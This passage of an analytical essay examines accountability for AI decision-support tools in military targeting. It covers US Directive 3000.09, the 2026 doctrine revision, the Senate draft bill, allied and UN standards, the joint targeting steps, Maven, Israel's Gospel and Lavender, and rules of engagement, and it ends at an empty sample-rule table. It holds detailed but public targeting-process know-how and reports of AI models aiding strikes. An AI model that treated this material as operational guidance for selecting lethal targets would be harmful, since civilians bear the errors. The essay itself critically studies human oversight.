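This is why the directive does not require a human in the loop. Suppose a naval commander has good evidence that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships. She launches an autonomous missile to search the area for an hour and attack any ship of a given class. The missile selects the ship, and nobody approves the target. The directive can allow this if the missile has passed its tests and senior review, because the commander exercised her judgment before the launch when she chose the area, the time and the class of ship.

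Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require that, and it sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Perhaps the official meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which would be a much weaker assurance than the phrase normally gives.

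### Human judgment and meaningful human control

Many states and scholars prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. The group considers control meaningful only if the technology is predictable and reliable, the user has accurate information about the weapon and the place where it will be used, and someone can intervene in time.

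The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract version in 2018, with two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. For instance, it does not attack when the presence of children is a reason to hold fire. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

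The naval commander might meet this standard too, if the area is small, the period is short and her evidence about the ships is good. The Cove's commander, who had ninety seconds to act on a partner's nomination, almost certainly would not. He could refuse, but he lacked the information Article 36 asks for. Under the American phrase, an official could argue that ninety seconds of judgment was appropriate for a target that was about to move.

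The United States has resisted the word "control", and its 2018 paper gives a good reason. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he approves by reflex whatever strikes the weapon recommends. Automation can also help carry out a human judgment, as when a guided missile hits the building the commander chose, where an unguided one would have hit the house next door.

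That is a fair objection to control in the narrow sense of physically operating the weapon. It is weaker against Article 36's version, which also covers what the user knows. It is also an awkward argument for a government that relies on human approval of AI nominations, because by its own account a reflexive approval involves little judgment. In practice, the two standards differ mainly in who sets the minimum. Supporters of meaningful human control want one minimum that applies everywhere, while the American phrase lets the department set the level for each weapon.

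### Why most decision support falls outside the directive

The Congressional Research Service notes that Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, along with unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines. The directive requires new testing when machine learning changes how an autonomous missile operates, but not when a supplier updates the model that ranks buildings for the lieutenant colonel's headquarters, even though the new model may rank them quite differently. Nor does it require that she can understand the screen, or that anyone senior has approved the product.

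Oddly, this directive may require two rounds of senior approval before a unit can fire an autonomous missile, but it requires none for a ranking tool that affects hundreds of strikes. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

Other rules do cover such software. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply whatever tools a headquarters uses, and so do the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. Under the first principle, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. But "personnel" includes everyone from engineers to generals, and the principle doesn't specify which of them must check what.

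### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine applies to headquarters software because it sets out how staffs choose and approve targets. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the US military, in its April revision of this doctrine, foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor it.

Monitoring a strike is a different duty from approving it. If an officer has to approve a strike, it does not happen until she acts, and she needs a reason to approve it. If she monitors, the strike goes ahead unless she notices a problem and stops it in time. After a mistake, an investigator can ask an approver why she signed, but it is harder to establish what a monitor saw and whether she considered intervening.

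How much this matters depends on the action. A system that mistakenly turns a surveillance drone towards a suspicious truck wastes some fuel, but one that mistakenly starts an attack on the truck may kill the driver. Doctrine ranks below a directive, so the revision cannot release an autonomous weapon from the reviews in Directive 3000.09. It has more influence over the steps before an attack, such as sending the drone or moving the truck up the list of targets, where the directive mostly does not apply. The revision is unusual in looking ahead, because joint doctrine normally describes capabilities that forces already have.

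### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

In a memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11), President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and orders new rules for governing AI in national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. For decision support, those rules may matter more than the new version of Directive 3000.09.

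Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for complying with legal and constitutional requirements, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability. The Pentagon official in the NOTUS article placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool "with the human operator and the chain of command". The memorandum and the official's statement both fit the Army's rule that superiors answer for everything below them. But the official named the operator first, and the operator has the least influence over which software the force buys, how it is tested and how long a check may take.

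The 90-day period for rewriting Directive 3000.09 ended in early September 2026. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public standard. By law, the defence committees must be notified of changes to the directive, so members of Congress might learn of a revision before the public does.

People who know the directive disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision would make it easier to kill people and so to go to war. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the job of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried, saying that the current version was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for a missile that might turn back on its own side, but less reassuring for a tool whose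 errors fall mainly on foreign civilians, because the force that uses it may never discover those errors. Horowitz still wanted Congress to write the central role of humans into law.

### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, so the committee was not trying to keep the technology out of the armed forces.

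The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the American directive, 3000.09, only requires designs that allow it. Systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS reports that the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. This would extend the standard to planning software used at headquarters, which 3000.09 does not cover.

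NOTUS points out that the draft still does not define the judgment. The Arms Control Association views the draft more favorably because it lists features that a system must have. An operator must be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control if it fails, and the system must supply adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. These are real improvements that engineers can test for, but they are features of the machine, and an operator could have all of them and still have only twenty seconds to use them.

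The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" covers both commanders and operators without ranking them, although "ultimate" suggests the last person in the chain of responsibility. After a bad strike, a ministry could use the phrase to blame either.

The draft is much firmer about nuclear weapons and would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

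None of this was law by early December. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it although it contained his own provision, citing its cost of $1.15 trillion and a lack of transparency, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only the Senate committee had approved. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber released a version on December 8. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), did not yet have a bill number. Until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, the Senate's wording has no legal force, and a later compromise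 could drop or weaken it.

If the wording becomes law, it would outrank whatever the Pentagon writes in the new directive. The department could no longer remove the standard by reissuing the directive, although it would still decide in practice what "appropriate" means.

### What allied standards say

Britain's main instrument is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including software that only advises. It implements ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems "must be clearly established". Its most useful provision requires major parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, who can be asked about a tool before it reaches a headquarters. That officer does not approve strikes, and the commander still needs to know what the officer found.

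NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, also cover advisory software. They state that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". This sentence names no post, understandably, because NATO's members command their own forces and would each have to choose the duty holders. In a coalition, though, one country's analysts may produce the nomination and another's commander may approve it. Both governments can endorse the principle without agreeing on which of them should have checked the evidence.

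When The Cove published its article, Australia's March 2026 Defence AI Policy still lacked the doctrine that would turn its principles into duties for particular commanders.

The United States also sponsors a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration is not binding, but it states that people who use or approve the use of military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Few of the other texts specify what the person who approves the use needs to know.

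In September 2025, 42 states told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in a joint statement that the group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument. The draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise that combines the American term, "judgement", with the rival term, "control". It would place duties on states, which would then have to assign them to people.

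| Standard | Status | Human role | Who holds the duty | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force within the Pentagon | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Named officials for approval; anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon for its use | Mostly not |
| US Senate committee draft | Not law | The same, plus ultimate human responsibility | The department, commanders and operators | Yes, for planning attacks |
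| UK JSP 936 | In force within the ministry | Clearly established human responsibility | Senior officers for responsible AI, among others | Yes |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Clear human responsibility | No named post | Yes |
| Draft text backed by 42 states | Under discussion | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | States | No, only autonomous weapons |

### The UN conference of November 2026

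States that wanted a treaty hoped to get a negotiating mandate at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

The 2026 UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu,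 the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. Campaigners mostly viewed it negatively. Further talks may produce a text, but the states that objected in 2026 will still be able to block it in 2028.

The treaty talks concern autonomous weapons, not software that nominates targets for a person to approve, so even a successful treaty would have changed little about the lieutenant colonel's position. The relevant standards for decision support are still national.

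### Naming a person without giving them the means to judge

Critics such as Human Rights Watch complain that these standards are vague. A more serious objection is that they can make a person responsible without giving that person the time, information or authority to judge. For example, on paper, the decision by The Cove's commander could satisfy every document in the table that applied to him, because a human being with the right rank made it. If the target turned out to be a clinic, he would have to explain it under the same documents, while the people who built the picture were in another country's chain of command.

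The documents may also place responsibility at the wrong stage. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a missile attack on a school in Iran in 2026 that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information, arguing that the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest and nobody had updated the database. If Baker is right, the most important duty was to keep the database current. A rule about human judgment over the use of force would direct attention to the officer who approved the strike, who may have judged sensibly based on the information displayed.

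Defenders of flexible wording reply that no single rule could suit every system. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a staff may spend days planning an attack on a bridge. A rule requiring someone to study the evidence for ten minutes would prevent the crew from stopping the missile in time, and it would be far too lax for the bridge. Technology also changes quickly, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that lawmakers can write a policy and find it outdated six months later. Under a broad standard, a commander who knows that she will have to explain a strike still has a reason to demand better evidence, and she can cite the directive or the ethical principles when a superior asks her to hurry.

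The reply justifies leaving the level of judgment open in a document that covers every weapon in the armed forces, but not in every document below it. Once a force has bought a tool for a particular task, it can specify what the approver must see, how long the check normally takes and when she must refuse. Directive 3000.09 begins to do this for weapons by requiring training, procedures and a senior review for the systems it covers. Most decision-support tools lack even these requirements, so the objection applies most strongly to the tools that armed forces now use most widely.

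Writing the limits down would also cost money. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that autonomous and AI systems work against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. With that cut, the office, like the lieutenant colonel, could be responsible for a judgment it lacked the means to make.

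## Targeting procedures: what each approval vouches for

Targeting procedures are meant to help a commander judge a strike by dividing the work among several offices. One office works out what a building is, another checks whether the law and the orders permit an attack on it, and a third estimates the harm to civilians. Each records its conclusion, so the commander who approves the strike has a file of their approvals. But none of these offices has vouched for the whole strike, and several have relied on what an earlier office wrote.

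Three manuals from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff show how this works for a deliberate strike, which staff plan in advance against a known target. They are the joint targeting doctrine (2018), the target development standards (2016), and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The military has since revised the doctrine and the methodology, so some details will have changed.

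In this system, a target is something that performs a function for the enemy. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes an example from the standards in which a terrorist network is the adversary and a front company that ships weapons to it would be a target. Most of the procedure therefore depends on a claim about what goes on inside a particular building.

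Suppose again that software nominates a building as a command post, but the building is a school. The table shows who would sign at each step, although many of these signatures are votes or database entries. The last column lists what such software can supply, which varies between headquarters.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature vouches for | What AI may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | An analyst in a command, service or agency | The building is worth investigating | Detections in satellite and drone images |
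| Target development | Target analysts, then a separate reviewer | The file contains the required facts and sources | Combined data, summaries, draft text |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies, by vote | The building does what the file says, as far as the agency's own intelligence shows | Some of the intelligence behind the vote |
| Validation | The commander, or a general or admiral acting for her | An attack would serve the objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement | Summaries of the file and the rules |
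| Collateral damage estimate | A certified analyst | The expected harm to civilians from a given weapon | Building outlines, population estimates, weapon options |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer | An attack would be lawful on the facts in the file | Summaries of the file and the rules |
| Approval | The engagement authority | The strike is worth its risks and costs | Ranked targets, recommended weapons |
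| Execution | The crew and their controllers | This is the right building and the approval still holds | Detections in live video |
| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | What the weapon hit, and whether to strike again | Comparisons of images before and after |

### From nomination to vetting

A nomination requires little evidence because it only starts an investigation. The Department of Defense says the 138th Field Artillery Brigade, deployed under the US command for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System and a related search tool to scan its region for enemy equipment. In a unit like that, software does much of the searching, and an analyst decides which detections to forward for investigation.

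Analysts then compile an electronic folder that describes the building's location, function, importance to the enemy and civilian surroundings, and lists the sources for this information. A separate reviewer checks that the folder meets the standards and returns it with comments if it doesn't. If it passes, the building becomes a candidate target.

In vetting, agencies outside the command vote on whether the target's description is accurate. Others decide whether to attack. The usual voters are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images. Each can agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards, an agency that has no intelligence of its own on the building abstains and must say why. If an agency doesn't answer, the staff must not record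 that as an abstention, and must tell the officer who validates the target that the vote is missing.

Vetting is probably the best check in the procedure, but it is slow. A session should cover about 20 targets, and agencies normally have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. Vetting is also optional, and the 2018 doctrine advises commanders to save it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or may have a civilian use, because the agencies could not vet every target. A school that looks like a command post should qualify, but only if somebody already suspects that it might not be one.

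The manuals differ on how an agency's vote affects responsibility for a strike. The 2016 standards describe vetting as "effectively distributing some risk" to the agencies. According to the 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the agencies' responses clarify the risk but do not "reduce or share in" it. The later version makes it clearer who answers for the strike, but it also means that an agency whose mistaken vote persuaded the commander bears little formal responsibility for the result.

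### Law, orders and the harm estimate

Validation is a check on whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, is responsible for it but can delegate it to a general or admiral. A military lawyer advises on the decision but does not make it. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If somebody has recorded the building as a school, the list should stop the process at this stage. If the file lists the building as a command post, the lawyer will correctly advise that a command post is a lawful target, but that advice will not protect the children inside.

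The collateral damage estimate is the most mathematical step. An analyst draws a zone around the target, using a table of the distances at which weapons could cause harm. If the zone contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst tries a more precise weapon, a delayed fuse or a different aiming point, any of which may shrink the zone. The analysis has five levels, and the fifth produces an expected number of civilian casualties.

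The Joint Chiefs of Staff methodology acknowledges that it assumes weapons work properly and leaves out passing cars, pedestrians and secondary explosions. If the analyst has no image of the area less than 90 days old, the commander must hear about the extra risk. The methodology also warns commanders not to treat its numbers as "ground truth".

A more serious limit is that the analyst is not responsible for identifying the target, only for confirming that somebody has positively identified it. According to a footnote in the same manual, operational experience indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The estimate mainly covers people around the target, and it normally counts those inside as civilians only if the file records a civilian use. If 200 children are in a building that the file describes as a purely military command post, the analyst can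 follow every step correctly and still leave all 200 out of the estimate.

### Approval, execution and assessment

The commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, so a single approval may cover many buildings. She can also delegate the approval. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. Below the threshold, she must still use her judgment, because the 2018 doctrine does not allow a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone to determine whether a strike goes ahead.

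Before firing, the crew and their controllers check that the target is at the planned location and that the reasons for attacking it still hold. They might notice a school bus at the gate, for example. But a pilot looking at a roof at night can usually confirm only that it is the building in the file, and has to rely on the file for what happens inside. After the strike, staff assess the damage, the weapon's performance, any civilian harm and whether another strike is needed. They might report the building's collapse as a success before anyone learns what the building was.

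Dynamic strikes, which are aimed at targets that appear during an operation, go through the same steps much faster. Files can contain less information, and the harm estimate may be a spoken judgment from an observer or aircrew. The Cove's commander, who had ninety seconds, was in roughly this position.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to military users. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map-based screen that combines many kinds of intelligence. The version used by the Middle East command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can select it and compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or launcher that could hit it. An algorithm ranks these options, and the user can then order the strike and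 watch the result. Language models answer questions and help develop plans.

Maven can therefore contribute to nearly every step in the table. Some of the work it replaces was worth eliminating. The Pentagon's AI chief said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and each transfer could introduce a copying error in the coordinates.

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the targeting cell, or team, from the Iraq war that began in 2003. That cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. It had more than 2,000 people, while the corps's cell had roughly 20.

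This is impressive, but it compares only staff numbers. It does not include the number of targets, an error rate or an estimate of civilian harm. Probasco interviewed people involved and watched one exercise to explain how the Army built the system, and deliberately left out operational details. The corps got its result in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, which have no civilians living nearby. It is also unclear whether the 20 include the analysts and engineers elsewhere who keep the data and models working.

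Later accounts of the result vary. CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates it to 2022 and describes 20 people doing work that had required 2,000. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a figure of one-tenth of the manpower for planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq war. That is ten times the proportion in *Beyond Targeting*, though it may refer to a different task.

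Less is publicly known about accuracy. US officials told Bloomberg that it could fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain where weather changes the landscape, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Soldiers in Probasco's study also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgment, but offers no measurement of either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the 2026 war with Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

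### How long each nomination gets

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, but the faster machines produce target nominations, the less time people have to review each one.

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift a day. If they spend no time on breaks, meetings or arguments, together they have 20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600 minutes a day for reviews. If the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, each nomination gets 9.6 minutes for all checks combined. With five checks, for instance on identity, function, surroundings, law and expected casualties, each check gets just under two minutes.

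At 5,000 nominations a day, reviewers have 1.92 minutes for each nomination, or about 23 seconds for each of the five checks. If one nomination in ten is wrong, they have 500 errors a day to find instead of 100, and a fifth of the time to find each one. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers to restore the original 9.6 minutes per nomination.

A sensible headquarters would spend most of its review time on the strongest nominations. It could spend 30 seconds each on rejecting the 4,500 weakest, which would leave nearly 15 minutes for each of the other 500. This division makes sense because a hasty rejection usually means a missed target, whereas a hasty approval can kill the wrong people. It works only if reviewers are free to reject nine nominations in ten, and a commander who measures success by the number of targets struck may not let them.

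The sum is an illustration, but its numbers are plausible. American forces carried out 1,000 or more strikes on the first day in Iran, and Al-Monitor reports that they were still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day three weeks later. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, but vetting 1,000 new nominations a day would take 50 daily sessions of the recommended size. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If all 20 reviewers worked at once on separate decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

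### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from Gaza, where Israeli forces used Gospel, also called Habsora, to find buildings to bomb and Lavender to find people. A +972 Magazine investigation, summarised by The Conversation, reported that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), Israeli intelligence sources said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A third system reportedly alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family.

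The sources said officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check why someone was listed or examine the raw intelligence. According to Longreads (2024), the source who described the 20-second checks that a target was male called the human role a "rubber stamp". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10 per cent.

At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 marked by mistake. Twenty reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could check the whole list in just over ten hours. Their check would catch an error only when the machine had marked a woman, so it would miss a man who merely shared a militant's name.

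The Israeli army disputes this account. According to the Inquirer, it maintains that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. In a written statement in April 2024, the army denied using AI to identify terrorists, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both sides agree that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about what that person had to do first, which the approval alone doesn't show.

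Abraham's sources also described preset limits on civilian deaths. They said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The army replied that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike.

A preset limit on expected civilian deaths changes what the approver decides. Suppose the limit is 15 and a strike on one junior fighter is expected to kill 12 civilians. The law's test of excessive harm applies to each attack separately, but an officer who treats the limit as permission only has to check that 12 is less than 15. In that case, whoever set the limit has already decided that killing this man justifies 12 civilian deaths, without knowing who he is or what his death would achieve. If the strike is later judged excessive, an investigation that examines only the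 officer will miss the person who made the most important decision by setting the limit.

American forces have also used such numbers, called noncombatant casualty cutoff values. In the 2015 methodology, the president or the defense secretary set the number, or a regional commander did if they had not. If the estimated noncombatant casualties from a strike exceeded that number, the decision went to a higher level. Used this way, the number limits what a commander may decide alone, and she still has to weigh every strike below it.

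The Pentagon removed these values from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected to the removal because the values had forced officials to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable before a campaign began. Her objection is a strong argument for setting a limit, provided that the person who sets it signs for it and the approver records a separate reason for each strike. Without those recorded reasons, approvers can easily come to treat any number of casualties below the limit as already permitted.

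### Where the procedures break

The approvals in a targeting procedure are only partly independent, because the lawyer, the harm analyst and the commander all start from the file's description of the building. Suppose five reviewers each miss half of the false nominations that reach them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 32 false nominations gets past all five. If all five make the same mistakes because they believe the same wrong sentence in the file, half get through. The real procedure falls between these cases, but closer to the second than the table suggests.

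AI can connect checks that used to be separate. The NGA has produced image-recognition models for Maven, and it is also one of the four agencies that normally vote on targets. According to Newswav, it uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If an NGA model detects the "command post" and an NGA analyst later relies on the same model's output when voting, the file will show one piece of evidence as both a detection and a confirmation.

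Old data can pass through every step in the same way. Under the 2016 standards, staff recheck the images and diagrams in a target file every five years during routine planning. In a crisis, they should recheck all the relevant ones before operations begin. Each command also sets the date when a target's intelligence expires and the target comes off the list. But agencies vet a listed target again only if somebody notices a significant change in its function. If a barracks becomes a school and nobody notices, the agencies don't vote on it again. An outdated record is one explanation for the strike on the Iranian school in 2026. Software that searches old databases faster will also find outdated records faster, unless its designers make it check each record's age.

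A program can easily flag every image over 90 days old, or compare a supposed command post with a current map of schools, and do so more reliably than a tired officer. People made terrible mistakes without AI, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both as failures that happened despite large staffs and rigorous processes. Using AI to look for reasons not to strike is at least as well justified as using it to find more targets, but nearly all the published results are about speed.

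Finally, some reviewers confirm only that every required field in a target folder is filled in and sourced. A complete folder used to be modest evidence of care, because an analyst had to work through the intelligence to write a convincing paragraph on what a building was for. A language model can write a convincing paragraph in seconds identifying the building as a command post, whether or not it is one, and the folder will look just as complete.

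The vetting rules already contain a partial remedy. An agency with no evidence of its own must abstain and say so, and nobody may count its silence as a vote. Commands could apply the same rule to every signature in the table, so that the lawyer, the harm analyst and the quality reviewer would each have to state whether they had seen any evidence about the building apart from the file. The commander approving the strike on the school might then see that five of the six signatures were marked "relied on the file".

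## Rules of engagement: decisions made in advance

A commander who reads "relied on the file" beside five of the six signatures knows that her evidence is thin. Whether she may attack anyway depends largely on her rules of engagement. Someone senior to her made part of her decision by approving those rules, often weeks earlier and far from the target.

### What the rules contain

Governments usually classify the rules for real operations, so outsiders seldom learn how those rules treat AI. Two public texts show how such rules work in general. The American standing rules of engagement are a 2005 instruction, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with many passages removed and may have revised since. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists model rules that any country can select and adapt.

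The model rules include four kinds of instruction. A permission might allow attacks on a named enemy force within a named area, and a prohibition might forbid attacks on a dam. An identification requirement sets out how troops must establish what a target is before they fire. A reserved authority keeps a decision for a particular commander. Many of the rules have blanks marked "SPECIFY", because a permission means little until somebody fills in the place, the weapon or the group of people.

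Rules of engagement cannot permit anything the law forbids, and they are often stricter than the law. For instance, a commander may ban every attack with foreseeable civilian harm, even if that harm would not be legally excessive. The rules also help define what counts as a failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 counted civilian harm beyond what the rules of engagement allow as a kind of "unintended engagement".

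Self-defence has its own rules. Under the American text, a unit commander always keeps the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Imminent need not mean immediate. People at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on the facts they know at the time.

Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members without first seeing them do anything threatening. AI matters much more in this second situation. A soldier who fires at a man aiming a rifle relies mostly on her own eyes, but a staff that attacks a building because a hostile force uses it has to trust the analysis that linked the building to the force. If software did that analysis, the permission to attack depends on the accuracy of its output.

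### Who decides, and who answers for it

In the United States, the secretary of defense approves the standing rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders then adapt them with "supplemental measures". Some of these need the secretary's approval, while others let commanders limit the use of force on their own authority. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them, and must report it upwards when they tighten a rule that the secretary approved.

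The two texts take opposite approaches to anything the rules don't mention. The American rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no rule restricts. Cole and colleagues take a restrictive approach, in which a commander must assume she lacks authority for anything the rules don't mention, except self-defence. If no rule covers a new targeting tool, the lieutenant colonel can probably start using it under the permissive approach, and she answers for that choice. The restrictive approach gives her a reason to ask first, and a more senior officer then has to answer in writing.

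Reserving an authority also moves responsibility upwards. In the model rules, a drafter can note that a rule is "retained" by a particular commander, such as the force commander. Nobody can then use the rule until that commander approves its use, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. A force commander who approves each case answers for choosing each strike. One who gives a blanket approval for two weeks answers for allowing strikes in that period, while a subordinate chooses the targets. An investigator should therefore ask which kind of approval the commander gave.

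Reserving approval of AI-assisted strikes for a general works best for a few unusual decisions. A general is further from the evidence than the battalion is, and would have only two minutes for each request if 300 arrived in a ten-hour working day. For other strikes, the general can delegate approval and keep responsibility for the conditions attached to it.

Whoever writes those conditions needs to understand the software. The American *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) tells military lawyers to learn what weapons and systems can and cannot do, and operators to learn the legal limits, so that the two "speak the same language". For an AI tool, that would include knowing where its developers tested it and which mistakes it makes.

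### Rules for AI outputs

The model rules on identifying targets in the handbook by Cole and colleagues are a good template, although the handbook predates tools like Maven. One allows identification only by sight, with binoculars if necessary. Another requires a set number or combination of listed means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals and data-link information. Others ban or allow information from a named force or source. A drafter could write a similar rule that a partner's model may not support positive identification, and The Cove's commander would then have known long before 0247 not to use the model for that purpose.

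If a drafter copied the list unchanged, the rules could permit AI-based identification without anyone having decided to allow it. A model's nomination may arrive over a data link, and the list accepts data-link information whatever its source. A rule requiring two means of identification might also accept one model's readings of a thermal image and a photograph, although a single flaw in the model could make both wrong. The rule has to require independent confirmation, from data the model did not use and by someone who has done more than read the model's conclusion.

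Drafters may also forget to include any rules on identification. For armed conflict, the handbook requires rules on whom troops may attack and on neutrals, but not on identification. It includes identification rules in its suggestions for air operations but not in those for land or sea, although a general note tells drafters to consider them alongside the rules on attack.

Limits on area and time matter more for software than for people, because a model can fail in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. ARI recounts that Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on American data gathered in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When staff tried to follow refugees with it after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. A sensible rule would therefore permit a model's nominations only where somebody has tested it, and would expire when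 the supplier changes the model.

The following sample rule, for a land campaign, puts these points together. The figures are invented.

| Clause | Who is answerable, and for what |
|---|---|
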